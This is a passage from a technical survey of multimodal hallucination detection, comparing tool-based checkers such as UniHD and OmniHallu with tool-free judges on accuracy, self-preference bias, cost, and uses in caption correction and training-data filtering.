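The second step alone added 14 points, compared with less than 3 from training alone. UniHD also has its judge examine a claim more than once, so some of the apparent benefit of tools could come from dividing the work into steps. However, GPT-4o gained only 2.4 points from the second step, and LLaVA-NeXT-32B lost 6.3.

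GPT-4o also scored 27.0 on VisionHall without seeing the image and 29.4 with it. Given a good human caption, it got most of its score from comparing two texts. Accurate written evidence can therefore be very useful to a judge, but object detectors and text readers supply much poorer evidence than a human caption does.

### Comparing the image-to-text scores

UniHD's macro-F1 also rose, to 86.0 on image-to-text and 89.3 on text-to-image, when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, according to later results on the project's code page, *An Easy-to-Use Multimodal Hallucination Detection Framework for MLLMs*.

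| Detector | Tools during checking | Image-to-text claims | Image-to-text segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HalDet-LLaVA*, 13B | No | 77.7 | – |
| Self-check, GPT-4V | No | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| UniHD, GPT-4V | Yes | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| ZINA | No | 83.1 (inconsistent row) | 85.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | No | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| UniHD, GPT-4o | Yes | 86.0 | – |

With GPT-4o as its judge, UniHD matches the best trained detector. The better judge raises UniHD's image-to-text score by 4.3 points, but the code page lists no self-check score for GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much the tools add. GPT-4o alone might also have scored in the mid-80s.

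The code page calls these claims the validation set. Developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a system, so HalDet-LLaVA's developers could have used these claims to choose theirs. The text-to-image results for HalDet-LLaVA and GPT-4o are consistent with a total of 392 claims rather than 395, but this difference is too small to affect the ranking.

UHDF, the version of UniHD with open models and separate sources of evidence, won the open-source track on hallucination detection in a competition at the NLPCC 2024 conference. Liu and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 86.6 on the competition's development set and 85.3 on its test set. The competition's page, zjunlp's *NLPCC2024_RegulatingLLM* (2024), comes from the group that also hosts UniHD's code. The competition had its own data splits, so the 85.3 isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table. It is well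 above the score of the GPT-4V version of UniHD on image-to-text but about level with it on text-to-image, so even a rough comparison depends on the mix of the two. Still, the results suggest that a tool-based checker doesn't need a closed model, and that how the evidence reaches the judge matters.

In *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024) detected hallucinations from a multimodal model's internal outputs, without tools or ordinary training. Such a model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the input. The team recorded every head's output on 20 hallucinatory and 20 non-hallucinatory examples and calculated each head's average for each class. They kept the 20 heads whose averages best separated the classes. For a new example, each of these heads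 votes for the class whose average is closer to its output.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B on MHaluBench from 24.0% to 85.1%, and that of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 34.7% to 80.8%. These scores aren't comparable with UniHD's either, because GPT-4o got 39.4% in the same test, which is worse than random guessing, while UniHD with GPT-4o labelled 86% of image-to-text claims correctly. Something about the test's format must have lowered the scores of the models' written answers. Still, the experiment suggests that a small model can contain information about a hallucination that doesn't appear in its answer. The signal seems specific to the task, since attention heads chosen on a dataset of harmful content reached only 55.3% on MHaluBench.

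### The same comparison on OmniHallu-Bench

OmniHallu-Bench, OmniHallu's test set, allows a comparison with newer judges and better captions. Of its 10,000 samples, 60% are descriptions and 40% are generated media, with images, video and audio in a 5:3:2 ratio. InternVL2.5-78B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro described the images. Of the labelled hallucinations, 35% concern objects, 25% attributes, 25% events and 15% relations. The benchmark has no class for facts or scene text, the two types of error on which UniHD's tools had helped most.

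Yang and colleagues tested four combinations of system and judge. Comparing them separates the effect of the tools from that of the judge. The scores are macro-F1 for claims.

| System | Judge | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | GPT-4.1 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| UniHD | GPT-4.1 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 76.8 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-5.2 | 83.0 | 81.8 |

UniHD's tools added 2.0 points to GPT-4.1 on image-to-text and 3.3 on text-to-image. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, they added 2.7 and 2.9. These gains are similar to those on MHaluBench, and GPT-4.1's gain again comes mostly from recall. So tools still helped after at least one change of model generation, even on a benchmark that doesn't test the tools' main strengths.

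OmniHallu's lead over UniHD is less convincing. In the main results it leads by 4.1 and 3.4 points, but its judge is GPT-5.2, while UniHD's is GPT-4.1. When both use GPT-4.1, OmniHallu scores 0.4 points lower than UniHD on image-to-text and 1.7 lower on text-to-image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2 gave their system a stronger backbone, and they base their case for the design on video and audio, where OmniHallu beats self-check even with GPT-4.1.

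OmniHallu's design gains it about 1.5 points over GPT-4.1's self-check, and switching its judge to GPT-5.2 adds another 4.5 to 5. About three quarters of its advantage over the self-check on images therefore depends on the better judge.

A stronger judge alone isn't enough, however. With GPT-5.2 as the judge but only one expert model instead of three, OmniHallu scored 77.6 on image-to-text and 76.7 on text-to-image, no better than GPT-4.1 with three experts. Two experts raised this to 80.5 and 78.9. GPT-5.2 seems to be better at weighing conflicting reports, which helps only when there are several. According to the paper, the judge receives only the experts' reports, not the image.

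The three expert models that vote in OmniHallu are among the four that wrote the image captions, so they checked some of their own work. If GPT-4.1 mistakes a kayak for a surfboard in a caption, it may well repeat the mistake when it checks that caption. The other two models can outvote it in OmniHallu, but not when GPT-4.1 checks alone. This overlap may explain part of OmniHallu's advantage over self-check, and that advantage might be smaller on captions from an unrelated model.

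The published numbers are also inconsistent, which makes small differences hard to trust. Accuracy is the average of recall on hallucinatory claims and recall on non-hallucinatory claims, weighted by the number of claims in each class. Every system was tested on the same image-to-text claims, so the weights should be the same in every row. But the reported accuracy and recall imply that hallucinatory claims make up about 10% of the test set in OmniHallu's row, 65% in GPT-4.1's self-check row and 73% in UniHD's, and these differences are too large to come from rounding. Correcting the table could easily erase the 0.4-point gap between OmniHallu and UniHD, and it might erase a 2-point gain too.

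On video and audio, where UniHD doesn't work, OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 beat the best self-check by 7.0 to 8.1 points. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the lead was only 1.3 to 1.9 points.

### Evidence in training and the missing baseline

Yang and colleagues trained OmniHallu's small verifier from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. By itself, the verifier scored 78.9 on held-out samples that shared no source images or recordings with its training data. That is high for such a small model, but the score isn't broken down by task, so it can't be compared directly with UniHD's 78.9 on image-to-text.

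Training rewarded the verifier for matching the human labels, for agreeing with the expert models' consensus, and for not being overconfident when the experts disagreed. Its score fell to 71.6 without the reward for agreeing with the experts, but only to 74.2 without the reward for matching the human labels. As with Xiao and colleagues' detector, much of the small model's performance seems to come from evidence that other systems supplied in advance.

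Yang and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.2 as a self-check on the images or put it into UniHD, so their results don't show how much tools would help a newer judge. If GPT-5.2 alone scored 83 on image-to-text, OmniHallu's detector and voters would have added nothing. If it scored 79, they would have added about as much as UniHD's tools did for GPT-4.1, or more. None of these studies tests a 2026 model with and without tools either, so the gains of 2 to 5 points come from models now at least a generation old.

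The gain from external tools will probably shrink unevenly as models improve. A model that reads small lettering well has little need for a separate text reader, so that part of UniHD's advantage is likely to disappear first. Web search should remain useful for longer, because improving a model's ability to read images doesn't add information about events after its training ended.

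## When does the judging model get the verdict wrong?

A judging model can get the verdict wrong even with evidence from tools. Chen and colleagues show two such cases with GPT-4V as UniHD's judge. In one, a tool returned wrong evidence and GPT-4V accepted it. In the other, the evidence was correct, but GPT-4V kept its original answer and got the verdict wrong. Fixing both problems at once is hard, because a judge that relies less on its tools will reject more of their mistakes but also more of their corrections. Chen and colleagues don't report how often either failure occurs.

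### Conflicts between a model and its tools

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how tool output changes a model's answers. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B six image tools, including a text reader, an object detector and a cropping tool, and had it answer questions from five benchmarks. They asked the model for its best answer so far before and after each of 15,782 tool calls.

The tool output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%, a net gain of only 19 right answers per thousand calls. In the other 78.3%, the answer didn't change. Some calls may also have helped at a later step, which these figures don't include.

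Some of the errors came from the model accepting wrong tool output. In a sample of tool calls, Liu and colleagues found 309 in which the tool was wrong and the model's previous answer was right. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because another model decided which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that check disagreed on 35% of the calls.

Liu and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a controlled experiment. They took photographs in which an object was known to be present and replaced the detector's output with their own message. When the model was told that the detector had found the object, it gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. The average fell to 0.142 when the model was told that the detector had found nothing. Adding an instruction to distrust tools that contradict the image raised the 0.142 only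 to 0.461. The 13.9% is probably lower because many wrong outputs in ordinary use don't bear directly on the answer.

Some drop is reasonable, since a missing box is evidence that the object is absent. If a detector returns no box for 10% of present objects and 90% of absent ones, a missing box is nine times as likely when the object is absent. If the model's probability was 0.95 before the message (the experiment doesn't include this number), the odds should fall from 19:1 to about 2.1:1, a probability of 0.68. A drop to 0.142 divides the odds by about 115, which would be justified only if the detector missed fewer than 1% of present objects.

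This model was answering questions, not judging claims, but UniHD's judge gets detector results in much the same form.

Models can also give too little weight to evidence against their own answers. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 attempts to solve text-only maths problems with tools. In 40% to 60% of the wrong attempts, the model's reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, and the model followed its own reasoning in over half of those conflicts. Evidence from an image can also fail to change a model's answer. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, 42% of the errors by five proprietary models matched the answer that the same model had given without the image, though some of these matches may be coincidence.

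These results need not conflict, because the outcome depends on how strong each source of evidence is. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) paired images with text passages that supported a different answer, then blurred the images and added noise to the text. A two-parameter Bayesian model accurately predicted which source the vision-language models would follow, including for combinations of blur and noise it had not been fitted to. A vision-language model may follow the text because the text is clearer or because the model gives text too much weight. Tool results usually reach a judge as text, so a judge that gives text too much weight would also give tool results too much weight.

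### Judges that barely use the image

A judge can also go wrong by relying too little on the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. On one test set, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time when it was given the image and 65.5% without it. On another, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

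The judges mostly preferred the more informative answer. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image doesn't show the name, while the other gave a made-up name and said it was written on a bench. The judge picked the made-up name, even though the same model answered correctly when asked directly. Across four judges, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right.

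Without using external tools, Zou and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 9.8% by having the judge first write a corrected answer based on the image and then compare both candidates with it. UniHD's attribute questions may help in a similar way. The bias may also be weaker in claim checking, where the judge doesn't have to choose between a cautious answer and a detailed one.

### Strong models make errors that are hard to detect

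HalDec-Bench is a much larger test of how well models judge captions without tools. Saito and colleagues collected captions from ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and images from five generators. Annotators labelled about 104,300 sentences, of which 16,800 were incorrect. The team checked 539 labels and found that 97% were right.

Each detector scores one sentence at a time against its image. The table shows AUROC for captions from four of the models, and the average over the eight in the main comparison.

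| Detector | ShareGPT captions | GPT-4o captions | GPT-5 captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama 4, 400B | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |

ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, made errors in 26.6% of its sentences, compared with 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer models make fewer errors, but the errors are subtler. None of the 21 detectors scored above 62.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

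Labelling mistakes can't explain scores that low. In the worst case, the 3% of labels that are wrong would all mark correct sentences as incorrect. About 40% of Gemini's supposed errors would then not be errors, but a perfect detector would still have an AUROC of about 80.

GPT-5 was also worse at detecting errors in generated images when the image generator made fewer of them. Its AUROC was 17.5 points lower on images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, which got 9% of the prompt sentences wrong, than on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which got 66% wrong.

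Detectors had particular trouble with wrong counts and wrong directions, such as a person facing left when the caption says right. They also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct. The detectors weren't given a sentence's position, so the cause must be its content. Opening sentences tend to give a general overview, and detectors seem to accept these too easily. Somewhat higher scores are justified, though, because first sentences contain fewer errors.

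A false sentence can also sound more plausible than a true one. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to the sentence. Incorrect sentences got higher probabilities than correct ones, perhaps because captioning models hallucinate what usually appears in the kind of scene they are describing. Llama 4 still detected many errors, so its verdicts don't depend on plausibility alone.

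Giving the detector the preceding sentences didn't clearly help. GPT-5-mini's AUROC rose by 1.1 points on one model's captions and fell by 0.7 and 1.6 points on those of two other models. Chen and colleagues judged all claims together on the grounds that claims provide context for one another. These results are some evidence against that reasoning, but isolated claims may need context more than full sentences do.

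### Judging one's own captions

Gemini 3 Pro is the best detector on average, but its AUROC on its own captions is 54.2, close to guessing. Gemini's captions are hard for every detector, so the whole drop can't be attributed to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output.

Comparing Gemini with GPT-5 gives a rough estimate of how much Gemini's score drops because it is judging its own captions. On captions from the six other models, Gemini leads GPT-5 by an average of 2.6 points (84.8 to 82.2). GPT-5 scored 60.4 on Gemini's captions, so the same lead would put Gemini at about 63. It scored 54.2, about nine points lower. Judging its own work therefore accounts for less than a third of Gemini's drop from 84.8, and most of the rest comes from the difficulty of the errors. The estimate is uncertain because Gemini's captions contain only about 190 incorrect sentences, which gives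 each score a margin of error of four to five points.

GPT-5 also scored six points lower than Gemini on GPT-5's captions, and GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own incorrect sentences than to Llama 4's. A model may misread an image the same way when it writes a caption and when it checks it, or it may favour wording it would produce itself, whatever the image shows.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tried to separate a judge's preference for certain models from the quality of those models' captions. They had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, then had every model score all 54,000 captions, both with and without human reference captions. Because scores also depend on how lenient the judge is and how good the captioning model is, the team standardized them within each judge and then within each captioning model. The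 standardized scores show whether a judge rates a model's captions more highly than the other judges do.

Koyama and colleagues found that all 12 models favoured their own captions, even with human references to compare them with. InternVL2.5-8B showed the strongest preference, at 3.02 standard deviations. The maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3, so this model was almost alone in rating its captions so highly. The measure doesn't show how large the difference was in points. Some related models also favoured one another, so choosing a different model as the judge may not avoid the bias.

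### When GPT-4V ranks GPT-4V

Self-preference matters when Chen and colleagues use UniHD to rank multimodal models by how often they hallucinate, because GPT-4V was both the judge and one of the models ranked. UniHD checked responses to 20 prompts for each of three tasks, and GPT-4V had the lowest hallucination rate in most conditions.

UniHD's accuracy on MHaluBench doesn't show that this ranking is fair, because none of the responses in that test came from GPT-4V. Suppose GPT-4V and another model both make false claims 30% of the time. At the error rates measured on image-to-text claims, UniHD would flag about 41% of the other model's claims (0.3 × 0.853 + 0.7 × 0.223). If it caught only 60% of GPT-4V's false claims and wrongly flagged 15% of the true ones, it would flag about 29% of GPT-4V's claims. GPT-4V would then appear much more accurate than an equally accurate model. The 60% and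 15% are invented, since Chen and colleagues didn't measure UniHD's accuracy on GPT-4V's responses.

They report that the ranking broadly agrees with established leaderboards and human evaluations, and GPT-4V may well have been the best model. But this agreement can't show whether its lead was the right size. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a paper on text models, measures self-preference by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgments of their quality. Human labels for GPT-4V's responses would allow the same check here, and ranking the models with a different judge would also help.

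The tools should reduce the problem somewhat, because Grounding DINO's boxes don't depend on which model wrote the caption. However, GPT-4V also answers UniHD's attribute questions, so it could make the same colour error in the caption, the evidence and the verdict.

### Finding the words that are wrong

A judge may correctly reject a sentence but blame the wrong part of it. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate errors precisely, using 2,155 examples with the incorrect words marked. Most are either descriptions of ordinary images or solutions to maths problems with diagrams.

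A detector's marked passage counts as a match if the words it shares with the correct passage make up at least half of all the words in the two combined. The score is

F1 = 2 × matches / (passages marked by the detector + passages that are wrong).

In one example, a response lists a cup, a spoon and a plate, and both "cup" and "plate" are wrong. A detector marks only "a plate". One of the two words in that phrase is "plate", which is just enough overlap to count as a match. With one match, one marked phrase and two actual errors, F1 is 2 × 1/(1 + 2), or 0.67.

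GPT-4o had the highest average among the nine general models, at 40.6%. HaloDet-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters that the team trained for the task, reached 53.8%. Both kinds of model often marked errors in responses that had none. The F1 for recognizing error-free responses was 39.0% for HaloDet-4B and 29.7% for the best general model.

On MHALO, the leading models identified over 90% of numerical and calculation errors but did worse on logic and spatial properties. This may not contradict the weakness with counts in HalDec-Bench, because MHALO's numerical category covers numerical values in general, not just counts, and a model that flags too much can still do well on a measure that includes only real errors. The tested models are also from 2024.

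Saito and colleagues made the task easier by telling the detector that the sentence contained an error and accepting a looser match, but the best model they tested, the larger Llama 4, still located only 24.2% of the errors. Splitting a caption into claims reduces this problem, because the detector has few words to choose from in a claim such as "the umbrella is green".

### Averaging several judges

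Averaging two judges' scores usually improves detection. When Saito and colleagues combined the smaller Llama 4 with GPT-5-mini, AUROC rose 4.2 points above that of the better single judge on GPT-4o's captions and 2.9 points on GPT-5's. On Llama 4's own captions, the combination scored 0.7 points lower than GPT-5-mini alone. They attribute this drop to the large gap between the two judges, and self-preference may explain part of that gap.

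Asking one model repeatedly can provide some of the benefit of using several judges. When the smaller Llama 4 reasoned through each sentence ten times and the team averaged its scores, AUROC on GPT-4o's captions rose from 71.1 to 75.0, and five attempts gave most of that gain. Researchers who attribute an improvement to using different judges should therefore compare those judges with repeated answers from one judge.

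Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted panel of judges also reduced self-preference. But a panel can't correct an error that all its members share. If three judges, each with a 20% error rate, all fail on the same 10% of claims and otherwise err independently, a majority vote gets about 13% wrong. Adding more such judges can bring the error rate closer to 10% but not below it.

Combining two judges raised AUROC by at most 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, which suggests that the judges miss many of the same errors. Yang and colleagues found that OmniHallu's voting has the same weakness when all its expert models have similar trouble recognizing a sound.

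### Judges that zoom and search while reasoning

UniHD writes all its queries before any tool runs. Newer multimodal models can use one result to choose the next step. *SenseNova-MARS* (2025), for example, describes a model that alternates between reasoning and using tools to search the web with text, search for matching images, or zoom in on part of a picture.

A judge like this could zoom in on the sea in the beach photograph to look for a fifth swimmer. It could also use an image search to check whether a landmark has been named correctly, which a text search for that name can't do. Zooming in would give the judge a clearer view, but the same model would still give the verdict, so self-preference could remain.

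Such models also have to learn when a tool is useful. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with rewards for correct answers and for good reasoning about tool results. Early versions learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required. The developers then added a reward for keeping the number of calls close to an expert estimate. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open models have the opposite problem and use tools even when they could answer without them.

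*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) has the model decide at the start whether to use tools, and tells it to use them for small regions and fine details. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier, ToolGate, to block calls that are unlikely to help. Its input is the question, the reasoning so far and the proposed call, but not the image. With Qwen3-VL-30B, ToolGate cut the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02. Accuracy rose by 1.65 points when the classifier was trained on similar questions, and changed little otherwise.

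These systems answer questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about judging claims. Still, they suggest that a judge should be able to decline a tool as well as call one. UniHD's "none" option allows this, but the judge has to choose it before the tools' results can be checked for agreement.

### Errors that outside evidence could correct

Wrong counts are the clearest case for an external tool, because an object detector provides a count that doesn't depend on the judge. This helps only if the detector finds every object. Neither UniHD nor OmniHallu has a suitable tool for catching wrong directions. A box around a person doesn't show which way the person is facing, so checking that would need a program that estimates body or head pose.

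Independent evidence could also help a judge catch errors that it misses because it wrote them or because they sound plausible. The judge would still have to accept that evidence over its own reading of the image, and GPT-4V failed to do so in Chen and colleagues' second case.

Saito and colleagues did compare UniHD with judges that use no tools, on two parts of HalDec-Bench. The scores are AUROC.

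| Checker | GPT-4o captions | Stable Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|
| UniHD | 62.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 61.0 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama 4, 109B | 67.7 | 81.1 |

Llama 4 beat UniHD on both, so a good judge without tools can outperform an older tool-based system. But UniHD's judging model isn't named in the comparison, so we can't tell whether the tools helped or hurt. UniHD is also designed to return labels, not scores, which can lower a detector's AUROC by leaving many statements tied.

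A more informative test would run one current judge with and without each tool, on captions from Gemini 3 Pro and from the judge itself. It would report results separately for counts, directions and scene text, and include some deliberately wrong tool results to measure how often the judge accepts them.

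## What does checking cost, and what are its verdicts good for?

Tools make a check somewhat more accurate, but also slower and more expensive. Yang and colleagues estimated the cost of checking one sample, such as a caption with its image. Their figures are averages across tasks, though UniHD handles only images.

| System | Model calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3 s | $0.02 |
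| UniHD | 4–6 | 12 s | $0.08 |
| OmniHallu, full pipeline | 5–8 | 15 s | $0.12 |
| OmniHallu with a trained filter | 1.7–2.8 | 6 s | $0.05 |

The large models probably account for most of this, because object detectors need little compute. SSAV, which queries a detector about each object in four ways, made 6,276 detector calls for 500 captions. This took Ren and colleagues just over three minutes on one consumer graphics card, or 0.37 seconds per image, and added 16% to the time LLaVA needed to write the captions.

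The extra accuracy is expensive. On image-to-text, UniHD with GPT-4.1 labelled 78.1% of claims correctly, compared with 76.2% for self-check. With 4.2 claims per caption, the extra $0.06 per caption buys about 0.08 more correct verdicts, or one for every 75 cents. Each additional correct verdict costs about 37 cents with OmniHallu, but that is mostly because its judge is GPT-5.2. For the price of one UniHD check, a user could run self-check four times and average the answers, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

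### A filter for the easy claims

The filter in the last row of the table is OmniHallu's small trained verifier. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the text into claims.
2. The verifier receives the image (or other input) and one claim, and answers "supported", "unsupported" or "abstain".
3. If it answers "supported" or "unsupported" with a probability above 0.85, that answer is the verdict.
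4. Uncertain cases go to the full set of experts and then to GPT-5.2.

Yang and colleagues trained the verifier with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The verifier answers the same question eight times, and each answer earns a reward with three parts:

R = 1.0 × R_label + 0.7 × R_evidence + 0.3 × R_calibration.

The parts stand for the human label, the experts' consensus and the penalty for overconfidence. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group,

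advantage = (R − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the experts wrongly accept a surfboard that annotators marked as a hallucination. If a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0, a verdict of "unsupported" scores 1.0 and "supported" scores 0.7, before any calibration penalty. The verifier therefore learns to agree with the annotators, but the gap between the two scores is small.

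Yang and colleagues don't specify the reward for abstaining. If an abstention counts as matching neither the label nor the consensus, it earns no reward from either, and guessing would usually earn a higher reward. Either abstentions are rewarded in some other way, or the 0.85 threshold is the main reason hard claims get passed on.

That threshold is useful only if the verifier's probabilities are accurate. Expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.042 with the full reward and 0.154 without R_calibration. If the 0.154 gap were all overconfidence, answers given with 85% confidence would be right only about 70% of the time, and the filter would misjudge many claims.

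| Use of the verifier | Samples that need the experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0% | 78.94 |
| As a filter | 34.2% | 80.52 |
| To reweight the experts' votes | 100% | 83.15 |

Yang and colleagues describe the loss from filtering as minimal, but this is hard to confirm because they don't say which tasks the scores cover or score the ordinary pipeline on the same samples. If the scores cover only images, where the full pipeline averages about 82.5, the filter would lose two points. If they cover all six tasks, the full pipeline's average, weighted by each task's share of the benchmark, is about 79.0. The small verifier would then match it alone, and there would be little reason to use the experts.

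The reported 66% saving in calls also looks slightly too high. The range of 1.7 to 2.8 calls is about 34% of 5 to 8, which would be right if the samples that the verifier settles needed no calls. But the verifier works on claims, so GPT-4.1 has to split every text into claims first. If the original 5 to 8 calls include that step, the filtered pipeline needs 2.4 to 3.4 calls, a saving of 53% to 58%.

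### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

The value of a verdict also depends on how common errors are. If a share p of claims is wrong, and a detector has recall r and a false-alarm rate f, the share of its flags that are right is

pr/(pr + (1 − p)f).

With GPT-4V, UniHD catches about 85% of wrong claims and mistakenly flags about 22% of correct ones. On MHaluBench, where 55% of the image-to-text claims are wrong, a little over 82% of UniHD's flags are right. The table applies the same rates to texts with fewer mistakes.

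| Claims that are wrong | Flags that are right | Errors among claims that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (MHaluBench) | 82% | 19% |
| 25% | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% |
| 6.5% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.4% |

Saito and colleagues found an error rate of 6.5% in GPT-5's descriptions. At that rate, someone reviewing flags from the GPT-4V version of UniHD by hand would go through almost five for each real error. For half its flags to be right, that version would need a false-alarm rate of about 6% with the same recall. With the newer GPT-4.1 as its judge, UniHD has a recall of 77.5% and a false-alarm rate of 20.1% on OmniHallu's benchmark, so still only 21% of its flags would be right.

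This is only an illustration, because the 6.5% is a share of sentences, while UniHD's error rates are for claims. A sentence often contains several claims, so the share of wrong claims is probably lower, which would make flags even less reliable. GPT-5's errors are also harder to detect than those of the 2023 models in MHaluBench, so recall would probably be lower.

When errors are rare, a checker's flag is weak evidence of an error, but a pass still lowers the risk of one. This matters because people may use a checker either to act on what it flags or to keep what it passes.

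### Correcting captions

Caption correction systems revise the claims that a checker flags. Woodpecker, the 2023 system that contributed code to UniHD, is an early example. Ren and colleagues describe a typical pipeline, in which a program extracts objects, attributes and relations from a caption and checks them with an object detector or a question-answering model. It then deletes, rewrites or regenerates whatever lacks support. They warn that early mistakes can carry over into later rounds, and that a question-answering model may itself hallucinate.

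SSAV, a 2026 successor, checks only objects and doesn't ask the captioning model to write anything new. In Ren and colleagues' examples, it removed mentions of handbags in a street scene, a bench in a picture of zebras, and a ball that a baseball player was supposedly about to catch. It left the rest of each caption unchanged.

SSAV substantially reduced hallucinations in LLaVA's captions, though perhaps nearly half of the objects it rejected were really there. It had many errors to correct because about a quarter of LLaVA's object claims were wrong. The trade-off is much worse with a more accurate captioning model. If 6.5% of claims were wrong, deleting everything UniHD flagged would remove nearly four true claims for every false one. The remaining text would be more accurate but would have lost 22% of its correct content.

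Such losses can be dangerous. Ren and colleagues mention people with impaired vision who rely on a model to alert them to obstacles. These users could be hurt if a corrector deletes a real obstacle from the description. Marking a doubtful claim as uncertain would be safer than deleting it, although a reader who sees four false warnings for every correct one may learn to ignore them.

### Filtering training data

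Developers often train multimodal models on captions written by other models, and a checker can help them choose which captions to keep. False alarms matter less here, because developers can generate another caption to replace a discarded one.

Saito and colleagues tested this with the smaller Llama 4, without external tools. They scored every sentence against its image and kept the highest-scoring 20%. Among sentences from GPT-4o, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. The improvement was larger for weaker captioning models such as ShareGPT.

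Keeping only the top fifth of sentences discards many more correct sentences than wrong ones. HalDec-Bench has 12,790 labelled sentences from GPT-4o, about 1,050 of them wrong. The top fifth would contain about 2,560 sentences, about 130 of them wrong, so the filter would discard roughly 920 wrong sentences and 9,300 correct ones.

The result is also a check on the base-rate table. If 8.2% of claims were wrong to begin with, then with UniHD's error rates only about 1.7% of the claims that pass would be wrong. Saito and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring fifth of sentences, yet 5.0% of those were still wrong. They used a different detector and counted sentences rather than claims, but the gap suggests that a pass is much weaker evidence that a modern caption is accurate than MHaluBench implies.

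Some of the improvement may also come from detectors being more likely to accept general opening sentences. A filter that keeps more of these sentences would lower the error rate partly by discarding the detailed descriptions a model could learn the most from.

Still, filtered captions mostly improved training. Saito and colleagues generated 5 million captions with Qwen-2 and used Qwen3-VL's scores to select about 1 million. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image-text matching model, on either the selected captions or a random selection. The table shows how often the correct match was among CLIP's top five results.

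| Training captions | COCO, find the image | COCO, find the text | Flickr8k, find the image | Flickr8k, find the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 90.2 |
| Random selection | 56.3 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 93.6 |
| Filtered | 58.6 | 77.1 | 84.1 | 93.0 |

Filtering captions helped in three of the four tests. In the test of finding COCO images, the gain from filtered captions was more than twice the gain from random ones. The main obstacle to filtering with tools is cost. At Yang and colleagues' prices, checking 5 million captions would cost $100,000 with self-check and $600,000 with the full OmniHallu pipeline. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that data filtering needs a lightweight detector, but in their tests larger models detected errors better.

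### Teaching a model to prefer accurate answers

A checker can also produce training data that shows a model which of two answers is better. Xiao and colleagues built such pairs with their trained detector, which uses no tools while checking:

1. A model answers a question about an image or describes it.
2. The detector marks the hallucinatory sentences and scores their severity from 1 to 3.
3. LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrites the answer to remove the marked errors.
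4. The rewritten answer becomes the preferred one, and the original becomes the rejected one.

They trained on the pairs with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer ŷ, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − S log(π(ŷ)/π₀(ŷ))]).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. S is the average error severity per sentence and weights the rejected answer, whereas ordinary DPO has no such weight. In a four-sentence answer, a single invented person (severity 3) gives S = 0.75 and a single slightly wrong colour (severity 1) gives S = 0.25, so the invented person gives the rejected answer three times the weight.

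The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. The error column gives the share of responses that mention an object not in the image. Coverage is the share of objects in a second set of images, AMBER, that the model's descriptions mention.

| Training | Responses with an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 53.6% |
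| Detector, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 47.8% |
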